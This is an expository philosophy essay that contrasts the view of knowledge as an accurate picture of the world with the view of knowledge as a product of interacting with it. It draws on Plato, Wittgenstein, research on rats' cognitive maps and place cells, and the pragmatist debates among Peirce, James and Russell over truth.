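# Mimetic and interactive epistemology: is knowledge a picture of the world or a product of interacting with it?

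## Two ways of thinking about knowledge

Mimetic and interactive epistemology are two families of answers to the old question in philosophy and psychology of what it is to know something. Mimetic epistemology, or the picture account, holds that to know a thing is to have an accurate likeness of it, as a good map is of the land. Interactive epistemology, or the interactive account, holds that knowledge consists in ways of acting on the world and responding to it, or at least grows out of them.

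Suppose a visitor arrives in a town one morning, having memorised its street map on the train. She can say which streets run parallel, that the station is north of the river, and roughly how far it is from there to the cathedral, but she hasn't yet walked down any of the streets. A resident has walked around the same town every day for thirty years. He can get to the market in thick fog, knows which alley floods, and goes round a closed road without stopping to think. But if he is asked to draw a map, he draws streets that don't join up. What does each of them know about the town?

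The visitor knows the layout and the resident knows his way about, but each can do a good part of what the other does. She can reach the market, slowly, by turning the map round in her head at every corner. He can work out that the station and the school stand on opposite banks, because he crosses the bridge to get from one to the other. This raises the question of whether one sort of knowledge underlies the other. A picture theorist will suspect that the resident has some kind of map in his head, because otherwise he couldn't manage in fog, and that he lacks only the knack of drawing it. An interactive theorist will reply that the visitor can't use her map until she can find herself on it and turn it to match the way she is facing. The map doesn't give her that ability, and on the interactive account the knowledge lies in the ability.

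### What the terms mean

A representation is anything that stands for something else and can do so correctly or incorrectly, such as a map, a sentence, a portrait and, if the picture theorist is right, some state of the visitor's brain. Its content is what has to be the case for it to be correct. If the map shows the station north of the river, it is right on this point if the station is north of the river and wrong otherwise. A misprinted map also has content, since without content it couldn't be wrong. Correspondence is the traditional name for the agreement with the facts that makes a belief true. The visitor's belief about the station is true because the station is where the visitor believes it is.

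The usual explanation of why the map is a map of this town, and not just a pattern of lines, starts from resemblance. Bickhard and Richie (1983), in *On the Nature of Representation*, call this picture account the "encoding" approach and give paintings and statues as its model cases. The resemblance need not be literal. The structure of the representation only has to match the structure of the thing, and the match can be very abstract. Bickhard and Richie think this approach has dominated the study of the mind throughout its history, so thoroughly that few people notice there is an alternative.

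Bickhard and Richie instead treat representation as an aspect of successful interaction. A creature that copes with its surroundings must be sensitive to what those surroundings allow and how they change, and this sensitivity, they argue, is the basic form of all representation. On this view, the resident already represents the town by being ready to turn left at the chemist's and to meet the steps just after. Interactive theorists therefore need not deny that people have representations. Some do deny it, at least for much of what people know, but others, including Bickhard and Richie, want to explain representations as something that acting creatures develop.

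Bickhard and Richie distinguish a strong picture account, on which all representation is encoding, from a weak one, on which encodings are one independent kind of representation among others. The weak account is a middle position. Someone who thinks that the visitor has an inner picture, that the resident has a skill, and that neither depends on the other holds a view close to it. Bickhard and Richie reject both accounts, arguing that encodings always depend on an interacting system that can interpret them.

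Neither label has a settled use outside this dispute. Rybačiauskaitė (2022), in *Towards a Diffractive Mimesis*, links mimesis with practices of reflection, which is close to the sense used here, and argues that it is compatible with accounts of knowledge making as performance. "Mimetic" here does not refer to René Girard's theory that people copy their desires from one another, or to the broader study of humans as imitative creatures in Lawtoo and Garcia-Granero's essay collection *Homo Mimeticus II*. In game theory, "interactive epistemology" means the study of what players know about one another's knowledge.

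### Three questions about the town

People who disagree about whether knowledge is a picture of the world or a product of interacting with it are often answering different questions. Marková points out that "knowledge" has so many meanings that its "construction" or "acquisition" can refer to processes with nothing in common. In the example of the town, there are at least three separate questions. What is it about the resident today that makes it true that he knows the town? How did he acquire that knowledge? And what makes it correct, so that it counts as knowledge rather than a confident mistake?

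Someone can answer "interaction" to one of these questions and "picture" to another. Suppose thirty years of walking have given the resident an accurate mental map of the town. Then he acquired his knowledge by interaction, but the knowledge itself is a picture.

There is some evidence that this happens. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth (1980), in *Differences in Spatial Knowledge Acquired from Maps and Navigation*, tested something close to the case of the visitor and the resident. They recruited 48 women. Half worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica and knew its first floor, a maze of hallways running through two buildings set at an odd angle, only from walking it for between one month and two years. The other half were students who had never been inside. The students memorised a floor plan until they could redraw it, which took about twenty minutes, and some studied it for up to another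 hour. An experimenter then led each woman round the building and had her point towards rooms she couldn't see and estimate their distance, both in a straight line and along the corridors. Back in an office, each woman marked the positions of rooms on paper.

The walkers pointed better, missing by a little over 22 degrees on average, while the map learners missed by 39. On paper the map learners did better, with errors of about 17 degrees to the walkers' 25. The walkers' pointing errors grew from about 17 degrees when the route to the unseen room had one or two legs to 31 when it had four to eight. For map learners, the number of legs made no reliable difference. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth take this as a sign that the two groups used different mental processes. On their account, a map learner inspects a remembered image and has trouble converting a view from above into a direction on the ground.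 A walker runs through the journey, adding up legs and turns, and has trouble converting it into a view from above. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth also mention that people in towns with irregular streets often cannot draw a street map that fits together, however vivid and accurate their memory of the routes.

Women who had worked in the building longer did better. Those who had worked there for one to two years placed rooms on paper about as well as the map learners and still pointed more accurately, though none of the walkers reported ever studying a plan. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth conclude that with enough walking, knowledge of routes gradually becomes knowledge of the layout, as if the walls had become translucent.

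This is tentative, because the experiment compared different employees at different stages instead of following the same women over time, and each stage had only eight of them. The staff and students also differed in ways other than how they had learned the floor. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth assumed from the start that walkers store a representation of their routes, so their results cannot show an interactive theorist that such a representation exists. They concede that other assumptions about the procedures might have led to the same predictions.

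A resident's knowledge of a town can also be something between a list of turns and a full map. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* gives the example of a newcomer who remembers passing a coffee shop on a long, wandering walk. She doesn't know its direction or distance, but she has learned which streets meet, so she can reach it by a shorter route she has never taken. Her knowledge has the form of a graph, a network of places and the links between them, which matches the town's connections but leaves out angles and lengths. Whether this counts as a picture depends on how closely a picture must resemble what it depicts. A picture theorist who accepts any match of structure will say that it does.

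Even a drawn map can reflect the order in which someone explored a place. In *Remembering routes*, Quesnot and Guelton (2025) sent people to explore an unfamiliar district of Paris for about an hour and then filmed them sketching it. Those who had gone without a navigation app tended to draw places in the order they had reached them. But the effect is weak. The time taken to reach a place accounted for about 7% of the variation in when it was drawn, and for about 8% among people who had used a mobile map, so going without a map can hardly be the whole explanation.

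The visitor acquired her knowledge by looking, and we can suppose that it consists in a remembered image. On one view, the image is correct if its streets are arranged as the streets of the town are. On another, it is correct if it gets her to the station and would get anyone else there who relied on it. An image that meets one standard usually meets the other, but a map with a mistake in a lane that nobody ever uses meets only the second. Someone who thinks that being correct is just working well will struggle to say what is wrong with that map. Someone who thinks that it means agreeing with the facts will say that the map was wrong all along, though nobody found out.

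The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose the interactive theorist is right that the resident's knowledge is a set of dispositions to turn left at the chemist's, go down the steps and keep the river on his right. One may still hold that these dispositions are correct because the steps do lead to the market. On this view, knowledge consists in interaction, but something like correspondence makes it correct.

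The three answers may still constrain one another. If only a creature that acts could have states with content, the answer about acquisition would settle much about the other two. But that claim needs an argument, and it doesn't follow from the observation that people learn towns by walking around them.

### Where the picture came from

The idea of knowledge as an image in the mind is older than philosophy's first full discussion of knowledge. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921), Socrates asks Theaetetus to assume that each soul contains a block of wax, a gift from Memory, the mother of the Muses. We press our perceptions and thoughts into the wax, as we would a seal ring, and we know a thing "as long as its image lasts". People differ in how well they learn and remember because their wax differs. Deep, smooth wax takes clear and lasting imprints, people with soft wax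 learn quickly but forget, and hard wax takes only shallow imprints.

Socrates uses the wax mainly to explain how anyone can believe something false. On this model, error is a mismatch between an imprint and a perception. For example, Socrates knows both Theaetetus and his teacher Theodorus, but when he sees them indistinctly from a distance, he matches the sight of one with the imprint of the other. This explains misrecognition rather well, but it doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic. Someone who takes seven and five to make eleven has confused eleven with twelve, but he is only thinking of these numbers, so there is no perception to mismatch with an imprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* calls this objection decisive, and reads Plato as exposing the assumptions behind the wax rather than recommending it. On this reading, the trouble with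 both the wax and the aviary of captured birds that Socrates tries next is that thinking lies less in the objects of thought than in what the thinker does with them. So the best-known early statement of the picture account already includes an objection that an interactive theorist could make. Aristotle and the Stoics nevertheless took up the image.

In the seventeenth century, philosophers placed the likeness in "ideas" rather than wax. Descartes had divided the thinking subject from the extended objects outside it. *Situating my view within the field of epistemology* places this split at the heart of the empiricist understanding of knowledge, on which outer objects cause sensations and the mind recognises and combines them. John Locke then argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), which the research project Linguistic DNA reproduces in its original spelling, that only some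 ideas are likenesses. Ideas of primary qualities, such as bulk, figure and motion, resemble the bodies that cause them. Ideas of secondary qualities, such as colours, smells, tastes and sounds, have "no resemblance of them at all"; the body has only a power to produce the sensation in us. So the visitor's idea of the square's shape is a likeness, but the resident's idea of the bakery's smell is not, even though he finds the bakery by that smell every morning. Locke's distinction leaves a large class of ideas that help us get about in the world but are not pictures of it.

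Immanuel Kant made the problem more general. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he argued that the mind supplies the forms, among them space, time and causation, under which anything can appear to us. If so, nobody can compare an idea with the thing as it is in itself to see whether the two are alike. A century later the American pragmatists began to treat a belief as something a person acts on. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued from his study of children that they build their knowledge by acting on things. In 1979 Richard Rorty attacked the idea of the mind as a mirror of nature.

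Kant's criticism concerns the correctness of knowledge, and whether anyone could establish it by comparing knowledge with the world. Piaget's mainly concerns how knowledge is acquired, which may be why Bickhard and Richie count him as a hybrid rather than an ally. A picture theorist can accept every observation of a child pushing blocks about and reply that the child ends up with a picture of the blocks.

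## Knowledge as a picture of the world

A child can have a picture of her blocks without having anything block-shaped in her head, so a picture theorist has to explain how one thing can be a picture of another without looking like it. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known explanation, though mainly for sentences. In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), he held that a sentence describes a situation by being a picture of it, and that the same is true of a thought.

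### Pictures that look nothing like their objects

Each element of a picture in this sense stands for an object. The elements are arranged in a definite way, which represents the objects as arranged in the same way. The picture must share with the situation it represents the possibility of such an arrangement, which Wittgenstein calls the picture's form, and it must have as many distinguishable parts as the situation. The likeness need not be visible. A printed score doesn't look like a symphony, and neither does the groove of a gramophone record. But a musician has a rule for getting the symphony from the score, and another rule would let someone reconstruct the symphony from the groove and then write out the score again. For Wittgenstein, the likeness between score, groove and sound consists in the existence of such rules.

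A picture shows a possible situation, whether or not that situation is actual. To find out whether the picture is true, we have to compare it with reality, much as we lay a ruler against an object. Wittgenstein's account explains error better than Plato's wax did, because his pictures have parts, while the wax holds imprints of single things. If the visitor believes that the station is south of the river, every part of her belief stands for something real, since the station and the river exist and one thing can be south of another. She is wrong only because these things aren't combined in the way she thinks, and her error need not involve perception.

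### Towns on a road

More recent philosophers have replaced "form" with a piece of mathematics. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual definition. Take the parts of a representation and some relation V that can hold between them. Then take the things represented and some relation H that can hold between those. The two sides share structure if there is a function f that assigns a thing to each part, leaving no thing out, such that for any two parts v₁ and v₂:

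V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

Mathematicians call a function that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism.

Suppose a road runs east from Ashby to Barton, Corley and Denham, which are 10, 25 and 45 km from Ashby. A carrier makes marks a, b, c and d on a strip of paper, at 0, 2, 5 and 9 cm from the left edge. The function assigns a to Ashby, b to Barton, c to Corley and d to Denham. Let V be "is to the left of" and H be "is west of". In six pairs of marks, the first is to the left of the second, and in each case the first mark's town is west of the second's. No other pair of marks or towns stands in these relations, so the strip and the road share structure.

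The rule has to hold in both directions. Suppose it required only that whenever one mark is to the left of another, the first town is west of the second. Then a strip with all four marks on the same spot would satisfy the rule, because no mark is to the left of any other.

The strip also preserves distances, at 1 cm to 5 km. Marks b and d are 7 cm apart, so Barton is 35 km from Denham, even if nobody has measured that stretch. If the carrier had put c at 3 cm, the order of the towns would still be right, but the strip would show Corley 5 km from Barton instead of 15. With c at 1 cm, the order would be wrong too. A strip can therefore be like the road in one relation, such as order, but not in another, such as distance, so calling it a likeness is incomplete without naming the relation.

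With a good strip, the carrier can plan a journey without making it. If her electric van goes 80 km on a charge, she can work out at home that she will have to charge it to get from Ashby to Denham and back, which is 90 km. Someone else can use the strip for a purpose that never occurred to her. A doctor who wants to open a clinic where nobody has too far to travel can see from the strip, but not from a list of instructions for delivering parcels, that it should go in Corley, because no town is more than 25 km from there.

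The account also explains what makes a representation wrong. The strip with c at 3 cm is wrong about Corley, even if every driver who relies on it goes straight through to Denham and never notices. Philips argues in *Mirroring without Metaphysics* that truth needs no deeper theory than this, because correspondence is just accurate representation, the relation between a good map and the terrain or between a good blueprint and a building. Representations can be accurate even though people choose their categories. Philips invents the "fleugel", an animal that weighs more than three pounds and can fly, and calls all other animals "fleegals". The classification is silly, but there are more fleegals than fleugels, and anyone can check this by counting.

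The distinction between the map (what someone believes) and the territory (the world) is largely taken for granted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Worley objects that it makes truth depend on a territory whose existence we have to assume before we have any standard of truth. Worley would rather call beliefs true to the extent that they predict experience. In the discussion that followed, a critic asked readers to imagine creatures living inside the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. There is a complete list of which cells are on at each step. No creature in the grid could write the list down, but each could still be right or wrong about what is on it. Worley answered that anything the creatures believe about the list is something they have inferred from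 inside the grid. That seems correct, but it concerns what the creatures can find out, so it doesn't answer the critic's point about what makes their beliefs true.

### Maps in the head

Paper strips are plainly representations, but it is more controversial whether anything in a brain is one. Defenders of the picture account have mostly argued by analogy with maps. Frank Ramsey called beliefs maps by which we steer. Robert Cummins, William Ramsey, Nicholas Shea and others have since argued that if some mechanism in the brain works as a map does, we have as much reason to call it a representation as we do a map. Facchin, a critic, observes that philosophers of cognitive science find this idea increasingly attractive.

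Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, try to say exactly what "works as a map does" means. They propose that the likeness between a representation and its object causes the user to succeed. To test this, one would change how closely the representation matches its object and see whether the user does better or worse. They credit the likeness rather than the representation alone because the same map in a rat's head would lead it to food in one maze and astray in another. If someone changed the map and the maze together, the rat would behave differently but do just as well. Only the fit between map and maze rises and falls with success. They add that a closer likeness helps only up to a point, because a map that reproduced every detail would take too long to use, and a model that follows past observations too closely predicts new ones badly.

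A thermostat doesn't contain a map by this test, even though the metal strip inside it bends further as the room warms, so that its shapes have the same order as the temperatures. The thermostat would still work if the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, as long as that shape switched the furnace as 33 degrees requires. But the carrier would get lost if she shuffled the marks on her paper strip in the same way.

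### Tolman's rats

The classic evidence for maps in the head comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman's laboratory. Tolman rejected the then dominant view that rats learn only to make particular responses to particular stimuli. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes his best-known experiment, published with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946, and reviews the attempts to repeat it.

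Tolman's team trained 56 female rats to cross a platform and follow a raised runway, with several right-angled turns, to a box of food. After a few days they removed the box, blocked the runway and added 18 new paths fanning out from the platform. Path 6 led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats whose choices the team counted, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, and nine chose the next most popular path. The team counted choices among 12 of the paths, so a rat choosing at random would have taken path 6 about 8% of the time. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, not just which turns to make.

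The experiment had problems. A lamp stood behind the food and was the only light in the room, so a rat could have found path 6 by heading for the lamp. The team did not count choices of the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, and used the rat's second choice instead. The rats also did not take the shortcut at once. All of them tried the blocked runway first, and they took three and a half minutes on average to settle on a path.

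Later researchers have mostly failed to replicate the result. Duvelle and Grieves found 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments in total. The animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance would predict in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no preference. One of the few successes involved four blind rats. Two teams that closely copied Tolman's apparatus and training saw no shortcutting. Duvelle and Grieves also considered the rats' breed, sex and training and the smells in the maze, and concluded that none of these explains why Tolman's rats did so much better.

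People do little better than rats at taking shortcuts. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had volunteers explore a virtual copy of the maze, and those who had no distinctive cue near the goal did not choose the direct corridor. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* reports three more virtual experiments, in which people either kept to the route they had learned or headed for the light. They did the same when the researchers added distant landmarks or gave them better cues from their own movement.

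Tolman's distinction between broad maps of a whole area and narrow "strip maps" of a single route might explain the later results. Mapping as Process' *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans* quotes his list of causes of strip maps, which includes brain damage, too few cues and too much repetition of the original path. Many of the later researchers did train their animals for much longer than he had. But longer training can't account for the results of the two close replications. A picture theorist can still say that the animals had a broad map and didn't use it, perhaps because the new paths made them want to explore. That may be true, but it means giving up the sunburst maze as evidence for the map. Duvelle and Grieves call the experiment, taken on its own, a poor demonstration of map-based navigation, which leaves open whether rats have maps.

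### Cells that stand for places

Recordings from rats' brains provide better evidence. In the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, each "place cell" fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, so an observer could tell where the rat was from which place cells were firing. In a neighbouring region, each "grid cell" fires at many points, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor.

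That alone doesn't make a map, because each cell might merely detect one spot, much as the thermostat's strip detects temperature. The cells also aren't laid out in the hippocampus the way the places they respond to are laid out in the world. They resemble a map because cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so a relation among the cells matches nearness among the places. While the rat sleeps or rests, or before it sets off, the cells can also fire in an order that corresponds to a route. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski suggest that the rat may be trying out several routes in this way and picking the shortest. If so, it is comparing routes without travelling them, as the carrier does in her kitchen.

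In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so it looks far more like a map than the hippocampus does. But the layout may exist only because short connections between cells use less energy. If so, Artiga points out, the animal would see just as well if the cells were moved around but kept their connections. A brain can therefore contain a literal map without using it as one.

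It is less clear how much of a map the hippocampus contains. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe the map as a layout in coordinates, with distances. But the tendency of cells to fire together directly shows only which places are near each other, and a network of connected places, like the cognitive graph of the newcomer who remembers passing a coffee shop, would preserve that too. They also only imagine the experiment that would best support their view, in which someone distorts the pattern of joint firing by a known amount and the rat's success at finding food falls in proportion.

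### Likeness is cheap

Even if brains are full of shared structure, likeness may not be what makes something a representation. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that likeness, unlike representation, is symmetrical. If the strip is like the road, then the road is like the strip, but the road doesn't represent the strip. Everything is also like itself, but hardly anything represents itself. A picture theorist might reply that a homomorphism can run in one direction only, for example when two marks stand for one town. But the carrier's strip has exactly one mark for each town, and it still represents the road without the road representing it.

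The mathematician Max Newman raised a worse problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued the year before that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, but nothing else about it. If we number four spoons in a drawer from one to four, we can list the six pairs whose first member has the lower number. On Russell's definition, a list of pairs like this determines a relation, so there is a relation on the spoons with the same structure that "is west of" has on the four towns. In the same way, any collection can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members. So if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

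Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928, which most readers have taken as an admission of defeat. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" has dropped out of the printed text, so Russell may have conceded less than people think. One could also insist that an arbitrary list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman expected this reply, and thought it would end in sorting relations into the important and the trivial, with no further basis for the distinction. He held that claims about structure are worth making only about a definite relation that we have already picked out. The carrier can pick one out by saying that she means "is west of". But there is nobody inside a rat's head to say which relation among its cells counts, or which relation among places it is supposed to match.

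Real physical relations are also plentiful. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) wanted a way to tell what a machine knows by examining its insides, such as whether a robot vacuum cleaner has learned human psychology. Flint tried defining the growth of knowledge as a growing match between a map and its territory. The match can't be a visible resemblance, because a computer stores a map as ones and zeros. Mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another, avoids this problem. But light that has bounced off the Earth leaves traces in rocks in orbit, so by this measure the rocks are steadily gaining knowledge of human affairs. Counting only digital information doesn't fix the measure, because a video camera that never stops recording would then know more than any person.

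Some readers of Flint's post were willing to say that the rock knows these things. Another suggested judging knowledge by how easily one can extract the information, measured by the length of the shortest program that would do it, but soon withdrew the idea because a short program can take impractically long to run.

### What use adds

Most defenders of the picture account give the same reply to all these objections. A likeness is a representation only when some system uses it to deal with the thing it is like. The carrier consults the strip to drive along the road, and not the reverse, which answers Goodman. Her use also settles which relation counts, because she goes by the order and spacing of the marks and ignores the colour of the ink. In the rat, the relation that counts is one that the rest of the brain responds to and that matters for getting food. The rock represents nothing because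 nothing consults it. Philosophers disagree about exactly how use gives a state its content, but they can accept this reply without settling that question.

Artiga shows, however, that it makes a large difference how strictly "use" is defined. A cricket has a nerve cell that fires much faster when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Some relation between the cell's two states will easily match some relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise, and the cricket escapes because the states go with the right sounds. On a loose reading, then, the cricket uses shared structure, and a simple alarm counts as a map. On a stricter reading, the relation itself must contribute to the animal's success. The cricket no longer qualifies, because it would escape just as well if the cell fired a hundred times faster in the alarm state than at rest instead of fifty. But a bee that has learned to link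 yellow with nectar still qualifies, because the link in its brain serves it well as a result of yellow and nectar going together in its surroundings. If a child paints the garden flowers pink, the bees that learn to look for pink will go hungry once the paint is gone.

The definition can be tightened further. One version requires some part of the brain to respond to the relation itself. Another requires the brain to calculate with its representations, as an insect may when it compares a remembered view of a feeding place with what it sees now and moves to reduce the difference. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski want representations to be somewhat independent of what is happening at the moment, as when someone plans a trip on a digital map. Artiga worries that, in each case, the added condition may provide the explanation while the shared structure contributes very little.

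With this reply, the picture theorist also gives up the view that knowledge simply *is* an accurate likeness, since likeness alone no longer makes anything a representation. Bickhard and Richie had said that an encoding always depends on an interacting system that can interpret it, and the picture theorist now says something similar. But the picture theorist can still explain success. Suppose two carriers use their strips in exactly the same way, but one strip has Corley in the wrong place, and only the carrier with that strip runs out of charge. Since both use their strips the same way, the difference must lie in how well each strip fits the road.

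A map that nobody uses still poses a problem. Flint considered the idea that knowledge grows when something's actions become better suited to its surroundings, but rejected it because of a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone acts on the chart. The crew surely knew more about the coast as the chart filled up. The natural response is that a representation needs only to be usable, but this has to mean usable by creatures that actually exist, with the abilities they actually have, because a sufficiently clever being could use the rock. The chart meets this condition because other sailors read charts of the same kind. For a rat that dies before running the maze again, we would have to look at what its brain was prepared to do with its place cells, which depends on the rat's dispositions to act as well as on any likeness inside it.

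## Pragmatism: knowledge as a guide to action

The American pragmatists tried to explain belief in terms of dispositions to act. Charles Sanders Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), held that the essence of a belief is a habit, and that thinking starts with a doubt, however slight, and stops when we have settled how we would act. When a passenger on a horse-drawn tram hesitates over whether to pay with a nickel or five coppers and then decides, he has moved from a small doubt to a small belief.

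If beliefs are habits, two beliefs differ only if they would lead us to act differently in some possible situation. Suppose the visitor learned her street map with north at the top and a friend learned it with south at the top, so their mental images are upside down relative to each other. If they would still take the same turns on every possible errand, then by Peirce's test they believe the same things about the town.

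Peirce turned this into a rule, now called the pragmatic maxim, for finding out what an idea means. We list the effects we take a thing to have that could conceivably matter in practice, and our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. In his simplest example, calling a diamond hard means that many other substances won't scratch it. Someone who knows what happens when a knife, a file or a piece of glass scrapes against a diamond already has the whole idea of hardness.

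Peirce then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and asked whether it was hard. In 1878 he answered that we could call it soft, though awkwardly, without getting any fact wrong. That answer fits badly with his own view that a habit includes what we would do in circumstances that may never arise. In 1905 he took it back and held that the diamond was hard because it would have resisted scratching.

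### The clock and the cow-path

The maxim is a way to explain what ideas mean. William James also used it to explain what makes them true, most fully in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, a lecture published in 1907. He accepts the dictionary definition, that a true idea agrees with reality, and asks what "agree" means.

James accepts the popular view that a true idea copies its object, but only for some ideas. If we shut our eyes and think of the clock on the wall, we get a fair copy of its dial. Unless we are clockmakers, we can't picture its mechanism nearly so well, yet we can have true thoughts about it using only the word "works". It is even harder to see what a copy of the spring's elasticity would be.

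Donaldson's *What was James's Theory of Truth?* calls James's clock a compelling counterexample to the copy theory, except perhaps in some extended sense of "copy". But picture theorists since Wittgenstein have relied on an extended sense. For them, a belief that a spring drives the hands has to match the clock's structure, so the example refutes only the cruder view that a belief must look like its object.

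James thinks an idea, whether in words or images, agrees with a thing if it guides us to the thing or its surroundings, or if it lets us deal with the thing, or with something connected to it, better than we could if we disagreed. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path. He thinks there must be a house at the end, follows the path, and is saved when he finds the house he had imagined. James takes cases like this as the model for all truth. He thinks "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean the same thing, namely that the idea can be followed up and fulfilled.

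James counts copying as "one very important way" of agreeing with a reality, though not the essential one. Suppose the lost man pictured a red house and the house was white. His idea got him out of the woods, but James can still count the red as a mistake, because if the man later told a friend to look for a red house, he would mislead the friend.

We never follow up most of our beliefs in this way. James's audience took the object on the wall for a clock without having seen inside it, and believed that Japan existed without having been there. He compares such beliefs to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them. Banknotes have value only because there is cash somewhere to back them, and beliefs likewise depend on somebody having checked some of them directly. Because things come in kinds, people who have opened one clock can also rely on what they found when they see another.

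The lecture's notorious sentence "Truth happens to an idea" sounds as if the belief about Japan became true only when somebody sailed there, but James rejected that reading in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909). He argued that a man is an heir before the executor has divided the estate, because the will and the legacy already exist. In the same way, an idea is already true if the circumstances that would verify it exist, whether or not anyone ever verifies it.

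### Does whatever pays count as true?

James also wrote that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, the leading English critics of pragmatism, took him to be identifying truth with usefulness. Counterexamples to that view are easy to find. As Donaldson points out, believing that he is the best candidate may help a shy man at a job interview, even if he isn't. Someone who memorises the digits of the square root of 17 gains many true beliefs that do him no good.

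James replies to the objection that some truths are useless. He argues that almost any fact may matter some day, so it is worth keeping a stock of spare ones. He says that the hundredth decimal of π is already fixed, even if nobody has worked it out, and anyone who came to need it would need the right digit. For James, useful ideas include those that would be useful if the occasion arose.

James has more trouble with false beliefs that are useful. He says that he means expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because later experience tends to contradict a belief that is merely convenient. But the shy man might get the job, enjoy it for thirty years and never hear about the other candidates. His belief would then have been useful for as long as he held it, and still false. James can reply that the man would have met with contradiction if he had looked at the other applications. That is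 a reasonable reply, but it means that the contents of the applications made the belief false, however useful it was to the man.

Moore didn't accept James's protests that his critics had misread him. Moore remarked that a philosopher may sincerely deny holding a silly view and yet have been holding it vaguely all the time.

In an essay on James in his *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Russell sums up James's view as "A truth is anything which it pays to believe", and objects that we usually can't tell what pays. He says it is far easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing it has done more good than harm. It is also hard to judge the effects of Rousseau's doctrines, which changed Europe through the French Revolution, because nobody can separate them all out and people's verdicts on them depend on their politics. Latinov (2026), in *Bertrand Russell and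 the Ethics of Truth*, describes a further objection that Russell made in 1945. To judge that a belief has good consequences, we need more beliefs about what the consequences are and whether they are good. If those beliefs are also true only when they have good consequences, the testing never ends.

James never proposed to settle ordinary questions of fact by adding up benefits. In his lecture, he argued that our perceptions and the relations between our ideas leave us very little freedom in what we believe, and that new theories must disturb established beliefs as little as possible. He thought we choose by elegance or economy only when several theories fit everything we know. Russell noticed this and concluded that the pragmatic test was meant for doubtful questions such as religion, where it is hardest to know which beliefs are beneficial.

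Russell's second objection is that James confuses a sign of truth with what truth is. We look in the catalogue to find out whether a library has a certain book, but when we say that the book is in the library, we mean that it is on the shelves. That would be what we meant even if the catalogue were perfect. Russell was willing to accept that useful beliefs are usually true, but he denied that "true" means "useful".

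James did not settle for the weaker claim. He challenged his opponents to say what truth is if it isn't the kind of leading he had described. The philosopher J. B. Pratt had replied that a belief is true if its object is as one thinks it is. James agreed, but asked what this "as" consists in. Suppose somebody utters the noise "skrkl" and claims that it is true. Something in the universe may be as the speaker says it is. But the noise isn't about that thing rather than any other unless some route leads from the noise to the thing, one that the speaker tends to follow and along which he could succeed or be frustrated.

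This is a strong point, and it resembles the objection Newman later brought against Russell himself, that structure is shared too easily to settle what a thought is about. But James uses the route to explain both what a thought is about and what makes it true. One can accept the first explanation and reject the second. In Russell's library, an entry refers to a book only because librarians have a system for finding books on the shelves, but the book may still be missing.

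Russell's third objection is that the belief that other people exist would work just as well for a man who was alone in the universe, so it seems that a pragmatist must call the belief true. This would hardly console him if he were lonely, because he wants other people to exist, not only a belief that works.

James answered a similar complaint from Pratt about headaches. I can't feel your headache, and I believe in it because of your expression and what you tell me. James says the pragmatist describes a world that contains both an idea and an object, and explains what it means for the idea to be true of the object. Whether there is a headache is a separate question. This answers the charge that pragmatists do away with facts. But if a true belief needs its object as well as its successful workings, James has conceded much of what Russell wanted. He makes his position less clear by adding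 that pragmatists always mean "true for him who experiences the workings".

### Secrets that stay buried

Peirce rejected James's account of truth too. In a passage that McCarthy quotes in *Does "The Knowing" Alter "The Known"?* (1996), he mocked the idea that the true is simply whatever is satisfactory in our thinking. He defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is bound to reach in the end, and the real as what that opinion represents. His example was the speed of light, which some people measured from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and others by experiments on the ground. Their results differed at first but moved closer together as the methods improved, regardless of what anyone had expected. Peirce allowed that everyone might agree on something false for as long as the human race lasted, but the truth would still be the opinion that investigation would reach if someone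 carried it far enough.

But some questions may be beyond any investigation. Either Richard III had the princes in the Tower of London killed or he didn't. If all the evidence is gone, investigators aren't bound to agree on either answer, and Peirce's definition seems to imply that neither is true. Peirce raised this problem in 1878, and philosophers call it the problem of buried secrets, after a phrase he used. He replied that we should never assume a clear question has no discoverable answer. Not long before, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This is a good reason not to give up early, but it doesn't show that evidence about the princes has survived.

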